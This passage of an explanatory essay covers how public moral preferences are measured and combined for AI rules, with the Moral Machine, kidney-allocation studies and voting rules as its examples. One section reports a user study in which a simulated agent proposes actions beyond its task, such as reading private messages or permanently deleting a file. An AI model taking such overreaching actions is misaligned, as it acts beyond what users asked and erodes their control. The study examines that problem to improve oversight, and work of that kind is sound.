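In the Moral Machine, the problem is serious for the weakest preferences. The AMCE for staying on course was 0.06. That could come from a population in which 20% always let the car stay on course, 10% don't care, and 70% prefer swerving but choose on that basis in only one pair in five, since 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.06. There is no evidence that visitors were like this, but it can't be ruled out from the AMCE alone. The AMCE for age was 0.49, which is too high for a majority to have had more than a trivial preference for sparing the elderly.

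### How the mix of scenes changes the result

An AMCE also depends on which scenes the researchers choose to average over. The Moral Machine's age dilemmas, for example, never had young people on both sides. Awad and colleagues later added a small number of dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, but left them out of the main results. They say that including these dilemmas with equal weight would have halved the effects of species, age, fitness, gender and social status, five of the nine effects measured.

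For age, for example, a young group would face an elderly one in half of the dilemmas, and visitors would spare the young group 74.5% of the time. In the other half, two young groups would face each other, and visitors would have to spare each one 50% of the time on average.

- Young: 0.5 × 0.745 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6225
- Elderly: 0.5 × 0.255 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3775
- AMCE: 0.6225 − 0.3775 = 0.245

The preference for more lives would keep its full size, because a larger group always faces a smaller one. The effects of lawful crossing, staying on course and being a pedestrian would grow, since these can decide a dilemma in which both groups are the same age. Lawful crossing, now fourth in the ranking, could well overtake age without anyone's opinion about age having changed.

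Awad and colleagues excluded the new dilemmas because they would make for "an unfair comparison between the nine attributes". That is reasonable, but the ranking therefore partly reflects a design decision. The exclusion also makes the Moral Machine's figures hard to compare with those from elections research, where experiments usually draw both candidates at random, so two women often face each other. An AMCE of 0.25 from such a study can describe as strong a preference as 0.50 from the Moral Machine.

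The site also showed scenes without crossing signals more often than scenes with them. Awad and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the answers, arguing that the original proportions "do not reflect distributions in reality". Equal weights don't reflect them either, because they treat jaywalking as just as common as crossing on a green light.

In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai examine how much this can matter. They reviewed conjoint studies in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% made every combination of attributes equally likely. One of these studies, by Ono and Burden, asked 1,583 people to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates who varied in 13 ways. Two thirds of the imaginary Republicans were neutral on abortion or in favour of abortion rights, whereas of 296 real Republican legislators, two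 were neutral and one was in favour.

De la Cuesta and colleagues recalculated the effect of being a woman on a candidate's chances, using the characteristics of actual members of Congress.

| Mix of congressional candidates | Effect of being a woman, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All combinations equally likely | −0.09 |
| Like real Republican legislators | −1.98 |
| Like real Democratic legislators | +5.69 |

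The original result suggested that gender hardly mattered in congressional races. With realistic candidates, women had a small disadvantage as Republicans and a larger advantage as Democrats. These two estimates come from simulations based on a model of the original answers, so their precision depends on that model. De la Cuesta and colleagues also estimated the effects directly from the original data, combining congressional and presidential candidates. Those estimates were in the same direction but too uncertain to rule out zero.

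The mix changes an AMCE only if the attribute's effect differs between kinds of scene and the experiment shows those kinds in the wrong proportions. For presidential candidates, the effect of gender was about the same whatever their other characteristics, so women had a disadvantage of about two points whichever mix the researchers used.

The amount of other information respondents see also matters. In another experiment that de la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed, sharing a voter's party raised a candidate's chances by about 62 points when voters saw few other facts about the candidates, but by only 38 points when they saw many. This is consistent with Bigman and Gray's results, where a large majority favoured saving women when asked about gender alone.

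For the researcher with the folder, suppose that asking before deleting raises approval of an agent by 60 points when the files are irreplaceable and by 10 points when they are temporary. If half of her scenarios involve irreplaceable files, the AMCE is 0.35. If only one in ten does, as in a typical folder, it is 0.15. Neither average would be much use to someone designing the agent, who needs the separate effect for each kind of file. Awad and colleagues reported some of their effects separately, for example for passengers and pedestrians, and anyone with figures like these can weight them by whatever mix they think is realistic.

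### Measuring agreement directly

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of people who gave each answer to each question. It needs no model, and it keeps answers such as "it depends" visible. In the next table, three people say, for each of four kinds of file, whether an agent may delete it or must ask first.

| Files | Dana | Eli | Farah | Share saying "may delete" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
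| Exact duplicates | May delete | May delete | May delete | 3 of 3 |
| Old drafts | May delete | May delete | Must ask | 2 of 3 |
| Files unopened for years | May delete | Must ask | Must ask | 1 of 3 |
| Family photos | Must ask | Must ask | Must ask | 0 of 3 |

The three people agree completely about duplicates and photos. Averaging across all four rows hides this agreement, because half of the answers are "may delete" and the group looks evenly split.

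With hundreds of scenarios, a reader can't take in every row, so researchers often add a single figure for agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is a common choice. It compares how often people disagree about the same item with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For the four kinds of file:

1. Each row has three pairs of people, which makes 12 pairs in all. Two pairs disagree about old drafts and two about unopened files, so observed disagreement is 4/12, or 0.333.
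2. The 12 answers consist of six of each kind. If you draw one answer at random and then another from the remaining 11, six of those 11 will differ from the first. Expected disagreement is 6/11, or 0.545.
3. Alpha is 1 − 0.333/0.545, or 0.39.

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. These three people agree more than that, but far from perfectly.

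Alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly everyone agrees. Suppose that Dana, Eli and Farah had answered "must ask" every time, except that Dana would let the agent delete duplicates. Eleven of the 12 answers would then be the same. Two of the 12 pairs would disagree, so observed disagreement would be 1/6. Two answers drawn at random from the 12 would also differ one time in six, so alpha would be 0.

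Alpha measures whether people distinguish between the items in the same way, and there is little to distinguish when almost everyone gives the same answer to everything. A low alpha can therefore mean either that people disagree or that they agree almost completely, and only the share of people who gave each answer can show which. Researchers also commonly use alpha to check people who sort texts by shared instructions, where a disagreement usually means that someone made a mistake. When people disagree about what an agent may do, there may be no mistake, and the disagreement may be the main finding.

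Alpha can't distinguish the wavering population from the divided one either. In every scene, 75% of people in each population spare the young, so disagreement within scenes matches what chance would produce, and alpha is 0. Telling the populations apart requires at least two answers from each person, which the Moral Machine collected by including two age dilemmas in every full session. The next table shows the pairs of answers expected in these two populations and in a third, where half the people always spare the young and half ignore age. All three have an AMCE of 0.50.

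| Population | Spare the young both times | Once each | Spare the elderly both times | Spread between persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone spares the young three times in four | 56.25% | 37.5% | 6.25% | 0 |
| Half always spare the young, half ignore age | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 75 in 100 always spare the young, 25 never do | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.43 |

The last column is the standard deviation of people's personal rates of sparing the young. Two answers are far too few to estimate any one person's rate, but they are enough to estimate the spread across a large crowd, provided that a person's first answer doesn't influence the second:

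spread² = share who spare the young both times − (overall share of choices that spare the young)²

In the divided population, this is 0.75 − 0.5625 = 0.1875, and its square root is 0.43. Awad and colleagues made their data public, so anyone could do this calculation for age and the other attributes that had two dilemmas per session.

When people answer more questions, researchers can estimate the spread for several attributes at once. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) gave each respondent 12 choices among three options. Its model assumes that the weights people give to an attribute follow a bell curve, and it estimates the curve's centre and width. A wide curve shows that people differ, but a bell curve has only one peak, so the model would represent two opposed camps as one very varied group. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) uses a model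 that sorts respondents into clusters and estimates separate effects for each cluster. This suits a question on which some people would let an agent delete almost anything and others almost nothing.

The section of the Nature article called "individual variations" compares groups, such as men with women and religious visitors with non-religious ones. Because no such group reversed a preference, Awad and colleagues conclude that individual variations are "not essential information for policymakers". But if 75% of men and 75% of women always spared the young and the rest never did, the comparison would show no difference between men and women, even though a quarter of the population always made the opposite choice.

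## Checking whether answers are stable and match what people do

Suppose 70 out of 100 people tell the researcher that an agent may delete old drafts without asking. Before relying on that figure, she needs to know whether they would give the same answer next week, whether they would keep it after thinking through their reasons, and whether they would let an agent delete their own drafts. An answer can pass one check and fail another. People can repeat an unconsidered opinion for years, and people who have thought hard about a question may still act differently when their own files are at stake.

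The Moral Machine could hardly test whether visitors repeated their answers, because it had so many possible dilemmas that Awad and colleagues consider it "extremely improbable" that a visitor would see the same one twice. A visitor who spared the young in one age dilemma and the elderly in the other may have wavered or noticed that one group was jaywalking. Better evidence on whether people repeat their answers comes from research on another choice between strangers, which of two patients should receive a donated kidney.

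### Asking the same people again

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session of the larger study had 60 pairs of fictional patients, who differed in years of life they would gain, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, hours they could work afterwards and weight. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The results cover only the 52 of 82 recruits who answered at least half of the questions.

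Participants stuck to their usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three easy repeated pairs, but only 86% to 88% of the time on the three hard ones. In one hard pair, Patient A would gain 25 years and had waited five, while Patient B would gain 20 and had waited seven. Only five of the 52 participants made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

This measure makes people look steadier than an ordinary retest would. Someone who picks Patient A in eight sessions out of ten counts as 80% stable, but two of that person's answers drawn at random would differ 36% of the time. Even someone who decided all 20 answers by coin toss would score about 59% on average. Boerstler and colleagues also cite a retest by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in which 8% to 20% of participants switched sides on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

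Haste doesn't seem to explain most of the wavering. On the hard pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, a median of eight seconds compared with six. The amount of information doesn't explain it either, since one of the easy pairs differed in just as many features as the hard ones. The closeness of the decision mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score both patients. The closer the two scores, the more often that person switched.

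Those weights came partly from answers to the repeated pairs themselves, which makes the argument slightly circular. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by estimating the weights only from the other pairs, and found the same link. Its 404 participants each completed at least three sessions and departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Only a third of the people who passed the attention checks completed that many sessions, so a typical respondent may be less consistent.

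People can change their answer to a close question without changing their opinion. Someone with little or no preference between two patients still has to pick one, and may pick the other when asked again. The forced choice hides this indifference, as it does with the Moral Machine's pictures, but repeating the question gives a hint of it.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided by fitting a statistical model to each session and comparing the models' predictions. Models from two sessions of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of all possible pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. This comparison understates how consistent people are, because each single-session model was fitted to only about 60 answers, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions. When Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants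 who always followed fixed rules, the single-session models made the same prediction only 88.6% of the time, so more than half of the apparent inconsistency was error in the models.

Some of the changes in answers may still reflect real changes in people's views. In the larger study, many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. A designer should respect the new answers if participants had worked out what mattered, and perhaps ignore them if they were tired. Keswani and colleagues concede that choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

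Wavering also biases totals. Suppose 90 out of 100 people believe that the agent must ask before deleting anything, and everyone gives the opposite answer one time in ten. On average, 81 of the 90 will say "must ask", along with one of the other ten, so the survey result will be 82%. Random wavering moves every share towards 50% and makes the public look more divided than it is. The researcher could estimate this effect by asking some respondents the same questions again a week or two later.

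### Asking people to explain themselves

People who repeat an answer may still change it once they have to defend it. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation. The interviewers asked which features should count, then presented three pairs of patients and asked for reasons. They took two of the pairs from the earlier research because many people had changed their answers to them.

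While explaining themselves, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One first said that working hours should be irrelevant, but then wanted to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their decisions. Another participant chose a patient with a dependent and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

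The interviews also brought out reasoning that simple preference models miss. Many studies of moral choices use a linear model, which gives each patient a score:

score = (weight of years gained × years gained) + (weight of dependents × number of dependents) + …

The model predicts that people choose the patient with the higher score. In that score, a second dependent adds as much as the first, and a dependent counts the same whatever else is true of the patient. One participant thought that losing a parent was as terrible for one child as for two, and so considered only whether a patient had dependents. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Two cared about child dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young. Half of the participants used a threshold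 or something similar.

A linear model assumes that people add up the features of each option. If they instead use thresholds and exceptions, it can predict many of their choices and still misdescribe what they care about. The Moral Machine's averages don't make that assumption, but they average over any thresholds and exceptions, so a rule such as "spare the young unless they are jaywalking" would show up only as a somewhat weaker preference for the young. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) addresses the problem by building rules from interviews into models of individual participants' choices about who should receive a kidney.

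Twenty interviews can't establish how often reflection changes answers, especially without a comparison group that simply answered twice. People may also invent reasons when asked for them. A survey could randomly assign half its respondents to write down their reasons before answering again, while the rest just answered again. If those who wrote down reasons changed their answers more, the difference would show the effect of giving reasons.

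### Approving of a car and buying one

In the 2016 study by Bonnefon and colleagues, participants approved of self-sacrificing cars but were reluctant to buy them. *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated reprint of the study, includes two surveys that measured this gap between opinion and conduct in other ways. In one, 267 people divided 100 points among different programs for a car. A program that would kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as one to buy. In the other, 393 people rated how likely they were to buy a self-driving car. The median was 59 out of 100 if the government left the programming alone and 21 if it required cars to minimise deaths.

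These surveys compare people's moral judgements with their predictions about their own behaviour. Both are stated preferences, since nobody in the surveys bought anything. The two answers do not contradict each other. A person can sincerely think that all cars should minimise deaths and still be tempted to buy one that protects their family, just as people who favour a tax may hope to avoid paying it.

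Which behavior is worth predicting also depends on the survey's purpose. Whether people buy self-driving cars is more relevant than how drivers steer in a panic, which is a poor guide to how a car should steer. In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan call refusing to buy the cars an "ethical opt-out", and their other examples include people who decline to register as organ donors. For the researcher with the folder, the relevant behavior would be what people allow an agent to do on their own computers.

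Opinions may also change as the technology becomes familiar. The 2016 study describes the gap in purchase intentions as public sentiment at the start of a new issue, "not guaranteed to persist". The same caution applies to the Moral Machine. Its published data end in December 2017, three months before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, so they can't show whether such deaths change people's preferences. The site stayed open for years afterwards, and later responses could offer a rough comparison, but a change in who visited could look like a change of opinion. Asking the same people before and after a widely reported death would be a much better test.

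### Rules for an agent, and what people then approved

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came closer to observing what people do. In the study, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip and some tidying up. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and the other seven went beyond the request.

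Yan compared three permission designs. In one, 34 people approved or denied every action. In another, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let eight run and referred ten, including all seven that went beyond the request, to the 44 participants. In the third, 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

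Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. The 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions in total. Their rules blocked 31 automatically, let 15 run automatically and sent 199 back to them for a decision. They refused 66 of those and approved 133, which made up most of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

The table shows how often people approved each overreaching action when the system asked them.

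| Action | Approving every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
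| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column leaves out people whose rule was "never", who would probably have refused more often, but this omission explains only a small part of the difference. When the actions that the rules settled automatically are included, 60% of overreaching actions went through under standing rules, compared with 40% when people approved every action. After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action and 14.5 points less than automated review, though the second difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

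Yan recruited some participants for the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. Among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the gap between setting standing rules and approving every action was even larger, at 25 points, although only 16 of them had set rules. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so their sense of control did not indicate how well each design stopped the agent's unwanted actions.

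### Unstable, inattentive or reasonable?

The best evidence for unstable preferences comes from comparing participants' decisions with answers they gave before the simulated day began. Of the actions that later came up for a decision under an "ask" rule, 56 matched a case in which the participant had said "never". Participants approved 24 of these (43%). That is a high rate of reversal, but the two questions differed. The earlier question was whether the agent should permanently delete "an old record of yours" on its own initiative, whereas the later one was whether it could delete a particular work timesheet. The other 109 approvals reversed no earlier "never", and approving an action after answering "ask me" is not a change of mind.

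Inattention is harder to rule out. People with standing rules spent about nine seconds on each decision, enough to read a short description but not to think about it for long. But they weren't approving everything blindly, because all of them allowed the call to the airport and fewer than half allowed the public post. The number of requests can't explain why they approved more, because they faced 10.9 decisions on average, compared with 18 for people who were asked about every action. Perhaps having set the rules made people feel that the agent was already under control, but this can't be tested with Yan's data.

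Many of the approvals could reflect a reasonable change of mind. Yan counted any action beyond the task as overreach, even if the user might welcome it, and many travellers would be glad of a call to check their flight. A change of mind is a less convincing explanation for the private messages, which 17 of the 23 people who saw the request let the agent read. However, the messages were imaginary, and approving had no consequences for the participants. After the simulated day, Yan asked them to mark each completed action as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Comparing these marks with the approvals could help separate considered decisions from careless ones.

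For the researcher with the folder, a high approval rate would not show that the agent may stop asking. Participants with standing rules approved deleting the timesheet 59% of the time, so an agent that treated this as general permission would have deleted it against their wishes the other 41% of the time. Participants who approved may also have wanted to be asked first.

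## Combining many answers into one rule

If a car with failed brakes must hit either three elderly jaywalkers or two children crossing legally, the Moral Machine's ranking doesn't settle which group the car should spare. The preference for more lives, second on the list, favours the elderly group. The preferences for the young and for lawful crossing, third and fourth, favour the children. The ranking gives average effects across many scenes, but a programmer needs a rule that decides this one.

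Aggregation means turning many people's answers into one rule. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single aggregate view to discover, because the result depends on whose views count and how researchers measure and combine them. Designers have to make these choices at the start, since even a vote on who may vote needs an initial list of voters. For example, if a car learns its driving style from its occupants, the people who breathe its pollution have no say. Counting only adults leaves out the quarter of humanity under 15.

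How the answers are combined also determines whether it matters how strongly people feel, as it does in an AMCE but not in a count of how many people prefer each option. If the same minority loses every time, someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

### A voting system built from the clicks

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, including Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan, built a working rule from Moral Machine data. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) contrasts this with Awad's account of the experiment as purely descriptive. Noothigattu and colleagues say that the site was meant to study how people decide, and that the idea of automating decisions came later.

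Their system has four steps:

1. **Collect choices.** They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors, about 14 each. They described every outcome with 23 numbers, including how many of each of the 20 characters it involved.
2. **Learn a model of each voter.** The model gives each of the 23 numbers a weight. An outcome's score is the sum of the numbers multiplied by their weights.
3. **Summarise the models.** They averaged the weights of all 1.3 million voters, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult each model.
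4. **Decide.** The car scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the highest. It does this only if it has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle the matter.

The models allow for wavering. The probability that a voter chooses outcome x over outcome z is:

P(x over z) = Φ(score of x − score of z)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%.

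The fourth step doesn't hold an explicit vote because the main theorem shows which outcome would win. The summary model describes an imaginary electorate in which a certain share of voters holds each possible ranking of the outcomes. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the highest-scoring outcome wins, or at least ties, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for rising in someone's ranking. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, including choosing the outcome ranked first by the most voters. They also proved that under two common rules, an outcome that wins from a long list still wins from any shorter list that includes it.

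The theorem is correct, but everyone in its imaginary electorate has the same weights and differs from the others only by chance. Such an electorate has no opposing camps, so it is unsurprising that the voting rules agree. Real voters have different weights, and dealing with their disagreements is the hardest problem. The system does this in the third step, by averaging.

Averaging can favour the option that most voters reject. If 60 voters have a gap of 1 in favour of staying on course and 40 have a gap of 2 in favour of swerving, the average gap is 0.2 in favour of swerving.

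- Votes for staying on course: 60 × 0.841 + 40 × 0.023 = 51.4
- Average gap: 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

A vote among the individual models would keep the car on course, but the averaged model swerves. The 40 voters prevail because their larger gap has more effect on the average. In these models, a large gap means that a voter chooses consistently, so the system gives more influence to more consistent voters.

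Such conflicts seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model gave the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two outcomes and 95.1% when there were ten. But this only compares models with each other, and it is unknown how the 1.3 million visitors would have voted in those dilemmas.

The individual models are also weak, since 14 answers are too few to determine 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten weights per voter, 30 answers from each voter produced the right collective winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 answers did so 92.4% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the shortage and point to a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, in which a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees judged who should receive donated food. Many answered as many as 100 questions,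 and the models predicted roughly 90% of their choices. That project also made a better choice about whose views to count, because its voters knew the work and many had a stake in the result.

Another assumption is that people add up fixed weights, which fits poorly with the thresholds and exceptions that Keswani and colleagues heard about in their kidney interviews. Noothigattu and colleagues also expect much of the noise from careless or uninformed answers to cancel out. Combining answers cancels random errors but not shared prejudices. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) illustrates this with a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close. Those guesses could be checked against the ox's true weight, but an average of moral judgements has no such check, and in parts of Europe it could reproduce a majority's hostility to Roma people.

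Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system can arguably make "credible" decisions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) observes that they don't directly equate a credible decision with an ethical one.

### What averaging does to a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines the averaging step with a simple model. The population consists of a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same preferences. Each group's weights form an arrow of length 1, and the angle between the arrows shows how much the groups disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree on half of all dilemmas, and at 180 degrees they disagree on all of them.

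The system averages the two arrows in proportion to the groups' sizes. The share of disputes that the minority wins is then:

minority's share of wins = angle between average and majority / angle between minority and majority

The next table applies this formula to minorities of three sizes, assuming that everyone answers honestly.

| How often the groups disagree | Minority of 10% wins | Minority of 30% wins | Minority of 40% wins |
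|---|---|---|---|
| One dilemma in six | 9.7% of disputes | 29.6% | 39.8% |
| Half of dilemmas | 7.0% | 25.8% | 37.4% |
| Five dilemmas in six | 2.3% | 12.5% | 25.5% |

A minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as it disagrees more with the majority. When the arrows representing the two groups' preferences point in nearly opposite directions, they largely cancel out, and what remains points mostly in the majority's direction.

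People may stop answering honestly if they know their answers will be used to program cars. Feffer and colleagues proved that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can shift its answers so that the average matches its true preferences exactly. For example, suppose an arrow represents each group's preferences, and a minority of 30% disagrees with the majority about half of all dilemmas. The majority can cancel the minority's influence by reporting an arrow about 25 degrees further from the minority's than its true one.

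They then looked for equilibria, situations in which neither group can do better by changing its answers. In every equilibrium where each group settles on a single set of answers, the majority wins every dispute. No such equilibrium exists if the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed.

The strategic result assumes that the groups report their weights directly and know each other's size and the direction of the average, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine clicked on pictures for fun. The result for honest answers is more relevant to the existing data, but it also assumes arrows of equal length, which Noothigattu and colleagues' system doesn't require. A minority with long arrows can gain influence, as the 40 consistent voters did in the earlier example. Averaging can therefore let a minority with strong preferences overrule a majority with weak ones, as well as the reverse.

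### How voting can be defended

A defender of averaging could reply that ordinary majority voting treats minorities worse. If the groups voted separately on each dilemma, a minority of 40% would lose every dispute, whereas with averaging it wins between a quarter and two fifths of them in the table. Feffer and colleagues note that taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in their model, but also means that the majority always wins.

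Another option is to choose one person at random and follow that person's preferences. A group that makes up 30% of the people then has a 30% chance of getting its way, and nobody gains by lying about their preferences. Economists have found this unattractive because it leaves so much to chance and ignores everyone else's views.

Another defence is to share out the decisions. If the same 51% of a population agree on every question, majority rule lets them decide everything. To prevent this, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, propose voting rules that take the whole series of decisions into account. One of these, Proportional Approval Voting, counts a voter's first win as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and picks the series of decisions with the highest total across all voters. With ten decisions and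 two opposed groups of 70 and 30 people, the larger group gets its way seven times and the smaller one three times.

Chandak and colleagues tried proportional rules on the Moral Machine data. They trained a model for each country, let the models vote on new dilemmas, and compared the results with those of one global model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country. Unless the countries' preferences were already very similar, the proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly. Chandak and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary, and it doesn't cover minorities within a country, because a single model represents all visitors from that country.

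This works well when winning one decision can make up for losing another, as when a university department hires someone in a different field each year. It works less well for limits on what an agent may do. Someone who thinks an agent must never read private messages will not be satisfied if it avoids reading them in 45% of cases.

### Asking what people can accept

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options society should permit, leaving the choice among them for later. Each voter rates how good every option is and says which ones are acceptable. The resulting list of permitted options can be long, short or empty.

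They give three reasons for refusing permission:

- **Too little support.** An option needs approval from a fixed share of voters, such as 50% or 80%.
- **Harm to a minority.** Under a rule they call the disapproval veto core, a group containing 30% of voters can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all prefer more than 70% of the other possibilities on the list to it. Larger groups can block more.
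- **A clearly better alternative.** If everyone accepts some option, an option that some people reject should not be permitted alongside it.

These rules can conflict. The veto core protects minorities but can permit an option that hardly anyone approves of, if the objectors disagree about what would be better. Dong and colleagues therefore propose the approval-weighted veto core, a variant that compares the number of objectors with the number of approvers instead of with the whole electorate. Thirty objectors facing 70 approvers have a blocking power of 30/70, or 43%, so they need to prefer only 57% of the list to that option. If objectors outnumber approvers, they can block the option whatever else is on the list.

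To test the rules on Moral Machine data, Dong and colleagues fitted a model with 24 weights to each of 137 countries. They generated 100 random policies at a time, each a set of weights that a car might follow, and ran 60 simulated elections with the countries as voters. In half of the elections, each country approved the 20, 30 or 40 policies that ranked highest under its model. In the others, each country approved the policies that matched its model on more than half of the dilemmas where the model showed a strong preference. The table compares the results with those of 60 elections built from 301 people's views about kidney patients.

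| Rule | Moral Machine: typical lowest approval for a permitted policy | Moral Machine: elections permitting a policy a minority could veto | Kidneys: elections permitting an option a minority could veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 52% | 0 of 60 | 37 of 60 |
| Veto core | 28% | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 61% | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| The same, with clearly worse options removed | 100% | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

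Every Moral Machine election included at least one policy counted as approved by all 137 models. This doesn't establish a worldwide consensus, because nobody asked the visitors which policies they could accept. The researchers derived approval from the models, and in half of the elections they fixed in advance how many approvals to assign to each model. Combining everyone in a country into one voter also hides disagreements within that country. This may be why a simple majority threshold never harmed a minority in the Moral Machine elections but often did in the kidney elections, where each voter was a person.

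Dong and colleagues' data on AI-generated answers are closer to real consent. In 319 cases, people ranked four answers to an ethical question and could mark any as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, the majority threshold permitted an answer that a minority could have vetoed. In 175, at least one answer was acceptable to everyone. Majority voting can therefore override a shared objection even when there is another answer that nobody objects to.

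### One hundred people and one agent

The researcher with the cluttered folder asks 100 people whether an agent may delete old files on its own, must ask first, or must never delete them. Fifty-five say it may act and 45 say never. To average the answers, she scores "never" as 0, "ask" as 1 and "act" as 2.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 55 against 45 | The agent may act | It crosses a line for 45 people |
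| Average | (55 × 2 + 45 × 0) / 100 = 1.1, closest to 1 | The agent must ask | Nobody chose this answer |
| 80% consent threshold | 55 is below 80 | No permission to act | 55 people don't get what they wanted |

Averaging also assumes that the steps from "never" to "ask" and from "ask" to "act" are equal, which she can't infer from the answers. Asking first may still be a good compromise, but to find out, she needs to ask people which of the three options they could accept, not just which they prefer. If all 55 supporters and 30 of the 45 opponents could accept an agent that asks, asking has 85% approval and passes the threshold. If only ten of the opponents could, approval is 65%, which is below the threshold, and the agent should leave the files alone.

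The veto core would also stop the agent from acting on its own if the 45 all find this unacceptable and rank it last. A group of their size can veto an option if its members prefer more than 55% of the options to that one, and the 45 prefer two of the three, or 67%. But suppose the researcher adds a fourth option, deleting the backups as well, which the 45 like even less. They now prefer only two of the four options, or 50%, to the original deletion, so their veto fails even though their opinion of that deletion hasn't changed. An approval threshold avoids this problem because it judges each option separately. Dong and colleagues proved that only threshold rules judge options separately while also treating voters and options equally and never penalising an option for gaining approval.

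The 80% figure is still a choice, and a threshold that high lets 21 people block something that 79 want. This is easier to justify for an agent than for a car with failed brakes. The agent can leave the files where they are, whereas the car will hit someone even if no outcome has enough support. A high threshold also makes more sense for permanent deletion than for moving files to a folder that anyone can restore them from.

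The supplier could avoid much of the problem by letting each user set the limits. It would still have to choose a default for people who never open the settings, as Baum points out for cars. And if several people share the folder, one user's settings could let the agent delete another's files.

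## Using the results as policy or as a test for AI models

Even if the Moral Machine had measured public opinion perfectly, a government would need a further argument to get from "most people want cars to spare the young" to "cars must spare the young". The argument that Awad and colleagues' article invites runs as follows:

1. Most people want self-driving cars to follow rule X in a crash.
2. People will refuse to buy the cars, or to share the road with them, if the cars follow a different rule.
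3. That refusal would be a great loss, because the cars should prevent many crashes.
4. So the law should require X.

A weaker version of the argument keeps the premises but concludes only that lawmakers should know that the public wants X, and may still decide against it. Awad and colleagues mostly defend this version, writing that policymakers should be, "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of how preferences differ between countries (quoted by Paulo and colleagues). Most critics attack the stronger version. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) state their conclusion in the title of their letter to Nature, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*.

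Only the preferences for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets held up well when people had other ways to answer, so a government that fully accepted the argument for turning the survey results into policy would have few preferences to enact.

### Would people refuse the cars?

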